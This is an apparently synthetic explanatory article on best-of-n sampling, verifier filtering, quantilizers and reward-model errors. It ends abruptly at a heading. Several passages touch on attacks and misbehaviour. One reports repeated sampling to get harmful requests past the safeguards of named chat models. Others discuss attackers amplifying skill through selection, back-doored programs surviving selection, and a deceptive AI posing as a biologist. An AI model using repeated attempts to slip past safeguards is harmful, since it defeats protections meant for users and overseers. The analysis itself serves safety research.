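# Best-of-n Sampling and Verifier Filtering: How Selection Raises Imitated Skill

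## Imitation, repeated attempts and selection

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better output from an AI model without changing the model. The model generates n attempts at the same task, a verifier scores each one, and only the highest-scoring attempt is kept. A verifier is anything that can accept, reject or score an attempt, such as a set of software tests, a second model or a person's reaction.

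A model trained only to reproduce the behaviour of certain people or programs is an imitator, and those people or programs are its demonstrators. An imitator's attempts are roughly as good as its demonstrators' work, some better and some worse. If a verifier can find the better ones, the selected attempt may be better than what the typical demonstrator would have produced.

### How a model imitates, and why its attempts vary

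The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the original form of imitation learning as learning a mapping from observations to actions, with people providing the actions. A driving model, for example, learns from records of what drivers saw and how they steered. Language models learn from text in the same way. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the writer used a little more probable.

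To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. A model at this stage is called a base model, and it only continues text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with a prompt from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base model continues the passage because nothing in its training marked it as a conversation.

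Attempts differ partly by chance, because an unusual token early in a proof can lead to a different method, and partly because the demonstrators differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that a language model imitates a group of people, each with their own abilities and biases, rather than one person. So it makes sense to think of a model as "a distribution over possible attempts", as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) does.

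### The argument for a human-level ceiling

If a group of demonstrators all deal with the same questions equally often, an exact imitator's average score is an average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best demonstrator (there is a formal proof). Abreu and colleagues show that an exact imitator can do better when people write mostly about what they know. It then answers legal questions mainly as lawyers do and medical questions mainly as doctors do, so it can beat any single lawyer or doctor on a test that mixes the two. Researchers in the field have still mostly assumed that imitators cannot beat their best demonstrator. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) says that imitation approaches are typically unable to outperform the demonstrator, but presents an algorithm that beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 simulated robot and Atari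 tasks. The algorithm injects noise to generate demonstrations with a known ranking, then learns a reward from that ranking. This goes beyond plain copying, because the algorithm learns from the ranking which behaviour is better, which is the kind of information a verifier supplies.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not take control of humanity, because no human ever has, and a model that did so would be imitating humans badly. Even if asked to write a story about a superintelligence that takes over the world, the model would write what a human author would write, and human authors cannot produce a plan that works. This argument is reasonable for an imitator's ordinary output, but it is weaker once an outside verifier discards 999 of every 1,000 attempts, because the remaining attempts no longer follow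 the human distribution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, also argues against the ceiling, on the grounds that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model has to factorise each product to predict what comes next. Scientists writing a results section can look at what happened in the experiment, while the model has to work it out. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a lot of knowledge about that person. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* adds the examples of stock prices and the output of chess engines, which already play better than people.

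One critic of Yudkowsky's argument accepted that the prediction task has no human cap but called the comparison with "being a human" a type error. The critic pointed out that human brains also predict their sensory input, a task that has no upper limit either, and argued that a task has a definite difficulty only once somebody fixes how well it must be done. The critic added that a system with limited resources would not spend them on predicting people's random slips. Yudkowsky answered that he only meant to refute the inference from "trained on human text" to "no smarter than human text". Another commenter saw no reason to expect real architectures to come anywhere near perfect prediction, and added that brilliant text no human would write counts as a prediction error. A third worried that in long outputs, each sampled token takes the model a bit further from human writing. For example,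 if a chess commentary wrongly reports that a queen was captured, the model will continue as if the queen were gone.

Yudkowsky seems right about the narrow point, but that point is about the predictor's ability, not the quality of its output. He compares the model to an actress who accurately reproduces her character's errors. She may be much cleverer than the character, but the audience still hears the errors. So accurately predicting human-written text does little to raise the ceiling on the quality of ordinary samples. The ceiling is higher for chess-engine records because the engines are already superhuman.

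### Three meanings of "better than human"

Arguments about the ceiling often run together three claims:

- The output is better than the typical demonstrator's.
- The output is better than the best demonstrator's.
- The output is better than anything a person could produce.

A model that learned chess from a thousand club players could surpass them in three ways. It could beat the average member, which would be useful but not very surprising. It could beat the club champion. Or it could play moves that no human would find, even with unlimited time. Evidence for either of the first two is not evidence for the third.

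Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives a more formal version for questions with numerical answers. The model is superhuman in the "weak" sense if its expected squared error is no greater than the average person's, and in the "strong" sense if it is no greater than the best single person's. The "medium" sense compares the model with the average of everyone's answers, which may do better or worse than the best individual. The "super-strong" sense compares it on each question with the person whose answer was closest. Abreu and colleagues use a definition from *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) that corresponds to the strong sense. Under this definition, a model transcends its demonstrators when its average reward on the test tasks is greater than the highest average reward of any one of them.

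A model can pass some of these marks with no verifier. Cunningham lists five mechanisms:

- Averaging many people's answers cancels their noise.
- People tend to write about what they know, so the model picks up each subject mainly from its specialists.
- The model can combine facts that no single person holds.
- Its built-in assumptions may suit a problem better than human ones do.
- It can absorb tacit knowledge, which people use in judging things but cannot put into words.

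In his analysis, cancelling noise and pooling expertise are enough for every sense except the super-strong one, which needs one of the other three mechanisms. Pooling expertise can lift even an exact copy above its best demonstrator, because the ceiling argument assumes that everyone deals with the same questions. Cancelling noise requires departing from exact copying, because a model that always gives the most common answer does not reproduce the group's disagreement.

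### Selection and its premises

Selection is another route, in which the verifier supplies the extra information. Verifiers come in three kinds. An exact checker, such as a combination padlock, almost never accepts a failure. A learned judge is a model that estimates quality, like the phone software that suggests the photograph from a burst of ten in which everybody's eyes are open. The third kind is human response, as when a comedian tries out twenty jokes in a small club and keeps the four that got a laugh.

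In language model research, exact checkers are mostly programs that run code or compare a final answer with the known one. Learned judges are more varied. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes general models prompted to score or compare outputs from reward models trained for the job, some of which grade the final answer and others each step. *FUSE* (2026) explains that best-of-n sampling usually relies on such judges, despite their mistakes, because expert labels take time and money. Adding more judges helps, but *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) notes that the members of an ensemble made up only of models share failure modes.

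The argument that selection amplifies imitated skill needs four premises:

1. Attempts at the same task vary in quality.
2. Good attempts occur, with a probability that is not vanishingly small.
3. The verifier recognises them.
4. Attempts are cheap enough for someone to draw many.

If all of these conditions hold, the selected attempt is better than the imitator's typical attempt, and therefore better than the typical demonstrator's. To beat the best demonstrator, the imitator must also sometimes produce an attempt above that person's usual level.

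The easiest premise to accept is that attempts vary. Whether any of them are good depends a lot on the length of the task. In a discussion of his essay *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Steven Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, where the model gets each step right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model produces a complete solution once in 10^20 attempts, which in practice means never, even though it can do each step some of the time.

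People can often judge what they cannot make, which makes recognition look easy. Cunningham gives the example of persuasive text, and cites work in which models trained on human ratings wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. Those models were not pure imitators, however, and it is unclear whether the human writers were aiming at what the raters rewarded. The evidence on machine verifiers is less encouraging. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) cites evidence that repeated sampling raises coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, far faster than selection can exploit it. In its own tests of AI agents, the remaining room for improvement was in selecting attempts, not generating them.

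Models can make repeated attempts more quickly and cheaply than people can. A human expert with a good verifier would also improve by trying a thousand times, but hardly anyone has the patience or the budget. The method also requires that failed attempts have few consequences. For example, it doesn't work on an account that locks after three wrong passwords, even if each guess takes very little compute.

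The question is urgent for attacks because an attacker may need only one success and can often ignore the failures. With repeated attempts, a model whose typical attempt is no better than an ordinary attacker's might achieve what normally takes a skilled attacker.

### Why most current models are not pure imitators

Almost everything above concerns models that only imitate, but most models in use in 2026 have had further training by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model makes attempts that are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two main forms. In RL from human feedback, developers use people's preferences to build a reward model, then train the language model to score highly on it. In RL with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests.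 The model samples a group of solutions to each problem, the checker scores them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. This closely resembles best-of-n sampling, except that RL uses the results of selection to update the model.

Imitation and RL are also hard to separate. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers now add a "mid-training" stage, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens of curated text, to prepare a model for RL. The guide reports that one RL recipe greatly improved Qwen models, whose earlier training was rich in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama models, which lacked such training. Training data may also not come from humans. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for a model released in June 2026, lists synthetic data among the model's training sources. If one company trains a model on the written reasoning of another company's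 RL-trained model, the procedure is imitation, but the imitated model got its skill from RL. Byrnes counts such cases as RL.

People disagree about how much of the skill comes from each stage. Byrnes attributes most of it to imitation. He estimates that even if RL took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model. Commenters objected that a few bits about how to reason can matter far more than many bits of facts about pastry shops, and that companies would be unlikely to spend so much on RL if it did little. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) say that the usual contrast between fine-tuning on examples as imitation and RL as discovery is too coarse to settle such questions.

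The evidence is better on how RL affects repeated attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which base models caught up with their RL-trained versions when both got many attempts, which suggests that RL mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL made one 14-billion-parameter model more reliable but less varied. Its success on a single attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, but its coverage with 64 attempts per problem fell from 0.667 to 0.633.

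*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that this limit is fixed. It attributes the limit to the standard training recipe, in which a problem that the model fails on every sampled attempt earns no reward and so teaches it nothing. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base version could reach.

Only pure imitators test the amplification argument directly. When an RL-trained model outperforms people, selection during training may be partly responsible, so the result cannot show that imitation plus a verifier would have been enough. RL-trained models can also understate the benefit of repeated attempts. If RL has already removed much of the variety in a model's attempts, drawing more of them will gain less than drawing the same number from the imitator it started as.

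## The mathematics of selection with an accurate verifier

Suppose a verifier ranks attempts exactly by quality, or accepts every success and no failure. Suppose also that attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. The gain from selection then follows from elementary probability. The results hold for any model, whether it was trained only by imitation or also by reinforcement learning. Training matters only when comparing the model with its demonstrators, because only an exact imitator's attempts vary in the same way as theirs.

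### The best of n graded attempts

For a task with graded results, such as writing an essay, we can rank everything the model might write from worst to best and give each essay a percentile between 0 and 1. A random attempt is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n attempts lands below percentile u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. The best attempt's average percentile is therefore n/(n+1), or about 0.91 for 10 attempts and 0.99 for 100.

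A symmetry argument also gives the probability that the best of n attempts beats a single attempt. If we draw n+1 attempts with no ties and set one aside at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the other n beats the one set aside with probability n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is the highest possible win rate against a single attempt if a tie counts as half a win. Ties can lower it a lot. If a model produces only two outputs, one good and one bad, with equal probability, its best-of-n win rate never exceeds 75%, however large n is, because half of the single attempts are good and can only be tied.

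How much better the selected essay is depends on the shape of the distribution, so it can't be worked out from a percentile alone. The table gives the expected quality of the best attempt for four shapes, in standard deviations above the model's average.

| Distribution of quality | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (hard upper limit) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
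| Normal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Exponential | 1.9 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Power-law tail (exponent 3) | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 32.0 |

If essay marks follow a normal distribution with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 essays gets about 75, the best of 100 about 85, and the best of 10,000 about 99. The gain grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, where n is the number of essays, so each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before.

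With a uniform distribution, the gain cannot exceed 1.73 standard deviations, and 100 attempts achieve nearly all of it. With an exponential distribution, each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount, about 2.3 standard deviations. In the last row, the chance of exceeding a quality x falls as 1/x^3, and each tenfold increase in n roughly doubles the quality of the best attempt. Scores on an exam marked out of 100 have a hard limit, as in the uniform case, while the number of people who share a joke probably has a heavy tail, as in the last row. The values in the four rows are close together at n = 10 and far apart at n = 10,000, so the results of a small trial are a poor guide to those of a very large one.

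An imitator can use selection to beat the best demonstrator's usual work with surprisingly few attempts if the demonstrators are inconsistent. Suppose the average skill of 1,000 demonstrators follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The best of them is about 3.2 units above the group's average. If each person's own attempts also vary by 1 unit, the imitator's attempts include both kinds of variation and have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The best of 60 attempts is then about 3.3 units above the group's average, slightly better than the best demonstrator's usual work. If each person's attempts were all equally good, the imitator would need about 1,000 attempts to match the best demonstrator. The best demonstrator would be far ahead again if they also selected the best of 60 attempts.

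### Tasks with only success or failure

Many tasks have no grades. The code passes its tests or it doesn't. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1−p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1−p)^n.

If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts, 95% for 300 and 99.3% for 500. Averaging this chance over a set of tasks gives the expected coverage. Sampling until an attempt passes, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, takes 1/p attempts on average.

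When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of n and p. A task that the model solves once in a million attempts therefore needs about 10,000 times as many attempts as one it solves once in a hundred to reach the same chance of success. Selection can draw out even a rare skill, but it takes about 1/p attempts.

### Why average coverage follows a power law

According to the formula, the chance of failure on any one task falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Measurements over whole sets of tasks found a much slower decline. The negative logarithm of average coverage fell as a power law, a·n^(−b), with constants a and b that depended on the model and the tasks. Once coverage is high, this quantity nearly equals the share of tasks still unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) sets out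 to explain why these earlier measurements differ from the formula.

On each individual task, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as the formula predicts. This held for Pythia models, which are pure imitators, on 128 mathematics problems. It also held for attempts to get 159 harmful requests past the safeguards of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B Instruct, all of which had further training after imitation. The power law appears only in the average across tasks, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

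A Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, shows how. Let the success rates p across tasks have a density proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1). The share of tasks unsolved after n attempts is the average of (1−p)^n over this density. Multiplying the density by (1−p)^n only changes β into β+n, so the average is a ratio of two normalising constants:

B(α, β+n) / B(α, β) ≈ C·n^(−α), where C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β).

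B is the Beta function, and Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. The exponent depends only on α, which controls how many tasks are nearly impossible. If all success rates are equally common (α = β = 1), the unsolved share is exactly 1/(n+1).

Suppose instead that α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, so the model solves 10% of tasks on its first attempt. After 100 attempts, 20% of tasks are still unsolved, and after 10,000 attempts, 2% are. If every task had a success rate of exactly 10%, only about 1 task in 38,000 would remain unsolved after 100 attempts. Progress is slower here because the model tends to solve the easy tasks early, so the remaining tasks get harder on average with each round of attempts.

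Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. Average coverage follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and the converse holds under mild conditions. This also explains why Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception, with failure falling faster than any power law. Every harmful request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the decline in average failure.

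The same idea can make forecasts of coverage more accurate: a researcher fits the distribution of success rates and calculates coverage from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a straight line to measured coverage on logarithmic axes. The forecast still assumes that the fitted curve continues below the lowest measurable success rate.

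A model may have no chance of solving some tasks. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call these tasks blind spots in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. As n grows, coverage approaches 1 minus the share of tasks that are blind spots, and even a perfect verifier can't raise it further. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, no task has a rate of exactly zero, so every task is eventually solved. A finite number of failures can't show whether a task's success rate is zero or just very small, so the share of tasks unsolved after n attempts is only an upper limit on the share that are blind spots.

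### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-n sampling can make any particular output at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. Let P(y) be the probability that the model produces output y in one attempt. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one of the n attempts is y. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of returning y is at most n·P(y).

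The proof makes no assumption about the verifier, so the bound holds even if the verifier is inaccurate or malicious. It also applies to whole classes of output. If one program in a million contains a back door, best-of-1,000 returns a program with a back door with probability at most one in a thousand, even if the verifier selects for back doors. The bound also holds for less strict selection procedures, such as the one in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which picks among the n attempts at random but favours those with higher scores.

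Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probability. If no two outputs score the same, best-of-n returns y with probability F(y)^n − G(y)^n, where F(y) is the share of attempts no better than y and G(y) is the share strictly worse. For the model's best output, this reduces to the coverage formula. When that output is very rare, its probability rises almost n-fold, so the bound is nearly tight. Best-of-n also makes below-average outputs rarer.

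Selection can never return an output that the model has zero probability of generating. This excludes very little in a language model, because the standard method of computing token probabilities gives every token more than zero. Any text could therefore be sampled, including proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. Some programs do rule out texts completely by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. In practice, the limit is nearly always that good outputs are too rare. If a proof has probability 10^(−30), best-of-1,000 returns it with a probability of at most 10^(−27), which is too low to be useful.

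The bound also limits how far selection can weaken Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of imitators. Discarding 999 of every 1,000 attempts makes any given behaviour at most 1,000 times as likely. If the imitator would do something catastrophic once in 10^15 attempts, the rate after selection is still at most one in 10^12, but if it would do so once in 10,000, the rate could rise to as much as one in ten.

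### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a safety proposal on a bound of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her "quantilizer", an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution. That distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them.

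The proposal addresses the problem that a stated goal rarely covers everything people care about. An agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if that were the most profitable plan. If very few human traders would try to cause a crash, then very few of the top tenth of human plans will involve one.

The top tenth of actions holds a tenth of the base distribution's probability, so a 0.1-quantilizer makes each of those actions 10 times as likely and gives all others zero probability. If no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of following the base distribution. For a general fraction q, the factor is 1/q. This bound holds for any nonnegative costs, even if nobody knows them.

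Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit. *When to use quantilization* explains that if no action's probability may rise by more than a factor of t, a strategy gets the most utility by raising the probabilities of the best actions by the full factor until it has used up all the probability. This strategy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

Best-of-n has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but its choices rank lower on average. For n = 10, the quantilizer's choice averages the 95th percentile (1 − 1/(2n)), while the best of 10 attempts averages the 91st, because sometimes all ten are mediocre. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* still recommended best-of-n as simpler and almost as good. An exact quantilizer has to know the score that marks the top fraction, and then sample until an attempt reaches it. This takes 1/q attempts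 on average, so the two methods need about the same number of attempts once the threshold is known.

People disagree about how much safety quantilization provides. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes building a quantilizer from a language model trained on human text. It argues that light selection makes the quantilizer about as safe as a person and not much more capable, while heavy selection can find the plan of an extraordinary biologist but also that of a deceptive AI playing the part of a biologist, since the training data includes text about such AIs too. It concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to about the extent that it is more powerful. One reply was that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that simply maximise, not safer than the model they sample from. That seems to me an accurate description of Taylor's aim, but it doesn't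 remove the trade-off between safety and capability.

The guarantee has two further limits. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes a hundred decisions, each of which can make an action up to 10 times as likely, a particular sequence of decisions can become up to 10^100 times as likely. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a lower limit on the cost, which it treats as the amount by which the stated goal overrates an action. If the goal can underrate actions without limit, people's ordinary behaviour may have large benefits that nobody wrote down, and selection may throw them away. Carey's theorem requires the average cost under the demonstrators to be bounded, but it doesn't require an upper limit on the cost itself, as a commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative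 Models* claimed.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. Selection came before training, and each quantilizer learned only by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the flawed score. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat a model that imitated all of them on a task with a hopping robot, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that model.

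### Measuring selection in nats

Best-of-n sampling can make an output at most n times more likely. KL divergence measures the average effect of selection. It is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one. Since no output becomes more than n times more likely, the KL divergence can't exceed log n, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

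A more exact figure comes from the percentiles. The best of n attempts lands below percentile u with probability u^n, so selection multiplies the density at u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected attempts gives

log n − (n−1)/n.

Researchers used this formula for years as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The formula treats every percentile as a different output, whereas each output of a real model occupies a block of percentiles. Moving probability around within a block doesn't change the probability of any output. When the calculation averages over each block, the KL divergence can only stay the same or fall.

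For a fair coin with heads as the better result, selection can at most turn a 50% chance of heads into certainty, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and keeps growing. Its error is small when every output is rare. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is about 0.00002 nats for n = 100 and δ = one in a billion. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones often don't. When an instruction-tuned Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at about 20 attempts.

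For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the distance. OpenAI calculated that best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, roughly the distance at which its reinforcement learning runs typically began to make the true objective worse. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples. OpenAI also found that best-of-n improves more per nat at small distances, while reinforcement learning needs less computation at large ones.

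### Selecting at every step

If a model gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time, independently of the others, a whole attempt is right with probability 1/2^20. A verifier that sees only finished attempts must therefore check about a million of them, on average, to find a correct one. If a reliable verifier instead checks every step, and the program redraws each step until it passes, each step takes two samples on average and the whole task takes about forty.

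If each of a task's L steps succeeds independently with probability p, it takes 1/p^L whole attempts on average to complete the task, but only L/p samples with a check at every step. In Byrnes's example of twenty steps at 10% each, this reduces 10^20 attempts to 200 samples. Similarly, a padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most forty tries if each dial clicks at the right digit.

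Graded tasks show a similar difference. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* considers a sequence whose score is the average of its steps' scores. Nearly all long sequences score close to the average, so the number of whole attempts needed for a fixed improvement grows exponentially with length. Suppose each step is right half the time and the aim is to get at least 60% of the steps right. About 1 attempt in 35 succeeds with 100 steps, and about 1 in 7 billion with 1,000 steps. Keeping the better of two samples at each step gets 75% of the steps right on average, at any length. Real text isn't a series of independent steps with separate scores, as the paper notes, and running a reward model at every step can take a lot of compute.

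Step-level selection also weakens the safety bound. Choosing among n candidates at each of L steps can make a complete output up to n^L times as likely, a weakness quantilizers share in repeated decisions. Beirami and colleagues show that the upper bound on KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of selections. For twenty steps with ten candidates each, the bound is 28 nats. Best-of-n on whole attempts would need about 4 trillion attempts to have the same bound. With the same compute, step-level selection can therefore reach both much rarer skill and much rarer misbehaviour than best-of-n can.

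### What a step check must know

The calculation with forty samples depends on an accurate check of whether each step is right, and correctness is harder to define for a step than for a finished answer. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a partial solution valid if some completion of it would pass the final verifier. They define a good step as one that keeps the solution valid and brings it closer to completion. Checking a step therefore requires information about how the attempt could continue.

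An exact verifier for finished work doesn't guarantee a practical way to check whether a partial solution can still be completed. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but finding out whether a half-filled grid still has a solution may mean solving it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with logic circuits. They take any circuit and build a second one that outputs "true" if either an extra switch is on or the first circuit outputs "true". Checking a full set of switch positions is quick. But turning the extra switch off is a good step only if some setting makes the first circuit output "true", and deciding that is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all cases.

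More sampling can't supply information the model lacks, either. Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe a task with many options, exactly one of them bad, and a model that proposes all of them equally often. Most proposals are good, but the samples look the same whichever option is bad, so drawing more of them can't identify the one to avoid. That information has to come from another source, such as running the code or checking it against known constraints.

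Errors also add up over a long task. If each step fails with probability at most ε, either because no candidate was good or because the program picked a bad one, then a task of L steps fails with probability at most L·ε, even if the steps depend on one another. Keeping the total risk below 1% over twenty steps therefore only requires keeping each step's risk below 0.05%. With a perfect check and a 50% success rate, that takes 11 candidates per step, or 220 samples in total if the program always draws all of them. This is more than the forty samples needed on average if the program stops at the first correct candidate for each step, but far fewer than the roughly one million full attempts needed on average if it checks only finished tasks.

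In software repair, visible tests and type checks give some evidence about a partial edit, but they don't guarantee that it can lead to a program that passes the hidden tests. The paper's experiments mostly select among finished attempts, so they provide little evidence about how well step-level selection works in practice. In formal proofs, a checker can confirm that each step is logically valid as it is written, but not that the step helps complete the proof, so it will accept an endless series of correct but useless lemmas.

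## The mathematics of selection with a verifier that makes mistakes

Most verifiers sometimes score a poor attempt above a good one, or accept a failure. Each extra attempt gives such a verifier another chance to be wrong, so beyond some point more attempts may stop helping or even make the result worse. The formulas again hold for any model, but most of the experiments used models that were trained further after imitation, so they don't directly test how much selection can improve a model trained only by imitation.

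### Scores that partly follow quality

If the verifier's score and the true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an attempt with score u has an expected quality of r·u. Best-of-n keeps the attempt with the highest score, so its expected gain in quality is r times the gain with a perfect verifier.

Suppose again that the essays' marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. With an accurate marker, the best of 100 is worth about 85. A marker whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality also gives about 85 to the essay it ranks highest, but that essay is really worth about 73. Choosing an essay truly worth 85 with this marker would take about 2 million essays.

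A correlation near 0.5 is realistic. *UniScale* (2026) reports 0.51 between a verifier's score and correctness, over 105,840 answers to 210 questions. A correct answer outscored a wrong one about 81% of the time. Because correctness is binary, 0.51 is only a rough guide to r. Figures like these can also overstate how useful a verifier is for best-of-n if they mix questions. Scoring easy questions higher than hard ones raises the figures, but best-of-n only compares attempts at the same question. On a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that correct attempts outscored wrong ones 79% of the time across all tasks but 75% within a task.

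### Rare errors with very high scores

With normal errors, a poor verifier slows progress but never reverses it. Other kinds of error can be much worse, even if the verifier's scores correlate almost perfectly with the true marks. For example, a marker might be accurate except for a fault that gives one essay in 1,000, at random, a score of 110. The table shows the expected true mark of the essay this marker selects.

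| Marker | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 75 | 85 | 92 | 99 |
| Correlation 0.5, normal errors | 68 | 73 | 76 | 79 |
| Accurate except for one essay in 1,000 | 75 | 83 | 72 | 60 |

The faulty marker's scores have a correlation of 0.99 with quality, and it does nearly as well as the accurate marker when choosing from up to about 100 essays. With 10,000 essays, the fault almost certainly affects at least one, and the selected essay is no better than a random one.

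Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the score as true quality plus an independent error, and keep only attempts that score above a threshold, which is similar to best-of-n with a large n. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed (roughly, extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality. Then, as the threshold rises, the expected quality of the selected attempts falls back to the model's average. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

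The difference depends on how an attempt is most likely to get a very high score. With normal errors, a fairly good attempt with a fairly large error is much more likely than an ordinary attempt with an enormous error, so high-scoring attempts still tend to be somewhat better. With heavy-tailed errors, the ordinary attempt with an enormous error is more likely. "Catastrophic" here means that the whole gain disappears, not that the result is worse than an unselected attempt.

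Both theorems assume that the error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably false in practice. Without independence, selection can achieve less even if the marker makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a marker's errors follow the same normal distribution for every essay, with a standard deviation twice that of quality. Selection can still raise quality without limit. But if the marker makes those errors only on essays within one standard deviation of the average and scores all others perfectly, very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre essays with large errors. As the number of essays grows, the quality of the selected essay approaches only one standard deviation above average.

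Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model with the Starling reward model to see which kind of tail real reward models have. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences that Starling overrated found only modest scores, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce those sequences. This is some evidence against heavy tails, but 16,000 samples would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million outputs.

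A low average error doesn't rule out such faults either. If the model produces an output with probability 1/C, an error of size e on that output adds only e²/C to the average squared error. A reward model with an average squared error of ε² can therefore be wrong about that output by as much as ε√C. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error is 0.0001, the reward model can give a worthless output a score of 1 if that output occurs only once in 10,000 attempts.

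Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss smaller than about a quarter of ε√C, where 1/C is roughly the probability that the model produces the good outputs sought. They also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy did not fall in this way under their alternative rule, which limits how far selection can move from the model's own distribution.

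*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K. When it lowered the scores of outputs that looked unlike the reward model's usual inputs, accuracy kept improving. Researchers don't agree on the best correction. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that earlier corrections are suboptimal when the goal is to win pairwise comparisons rather than raise the average reward, and they propose a different one.

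### Checks that accept or reject

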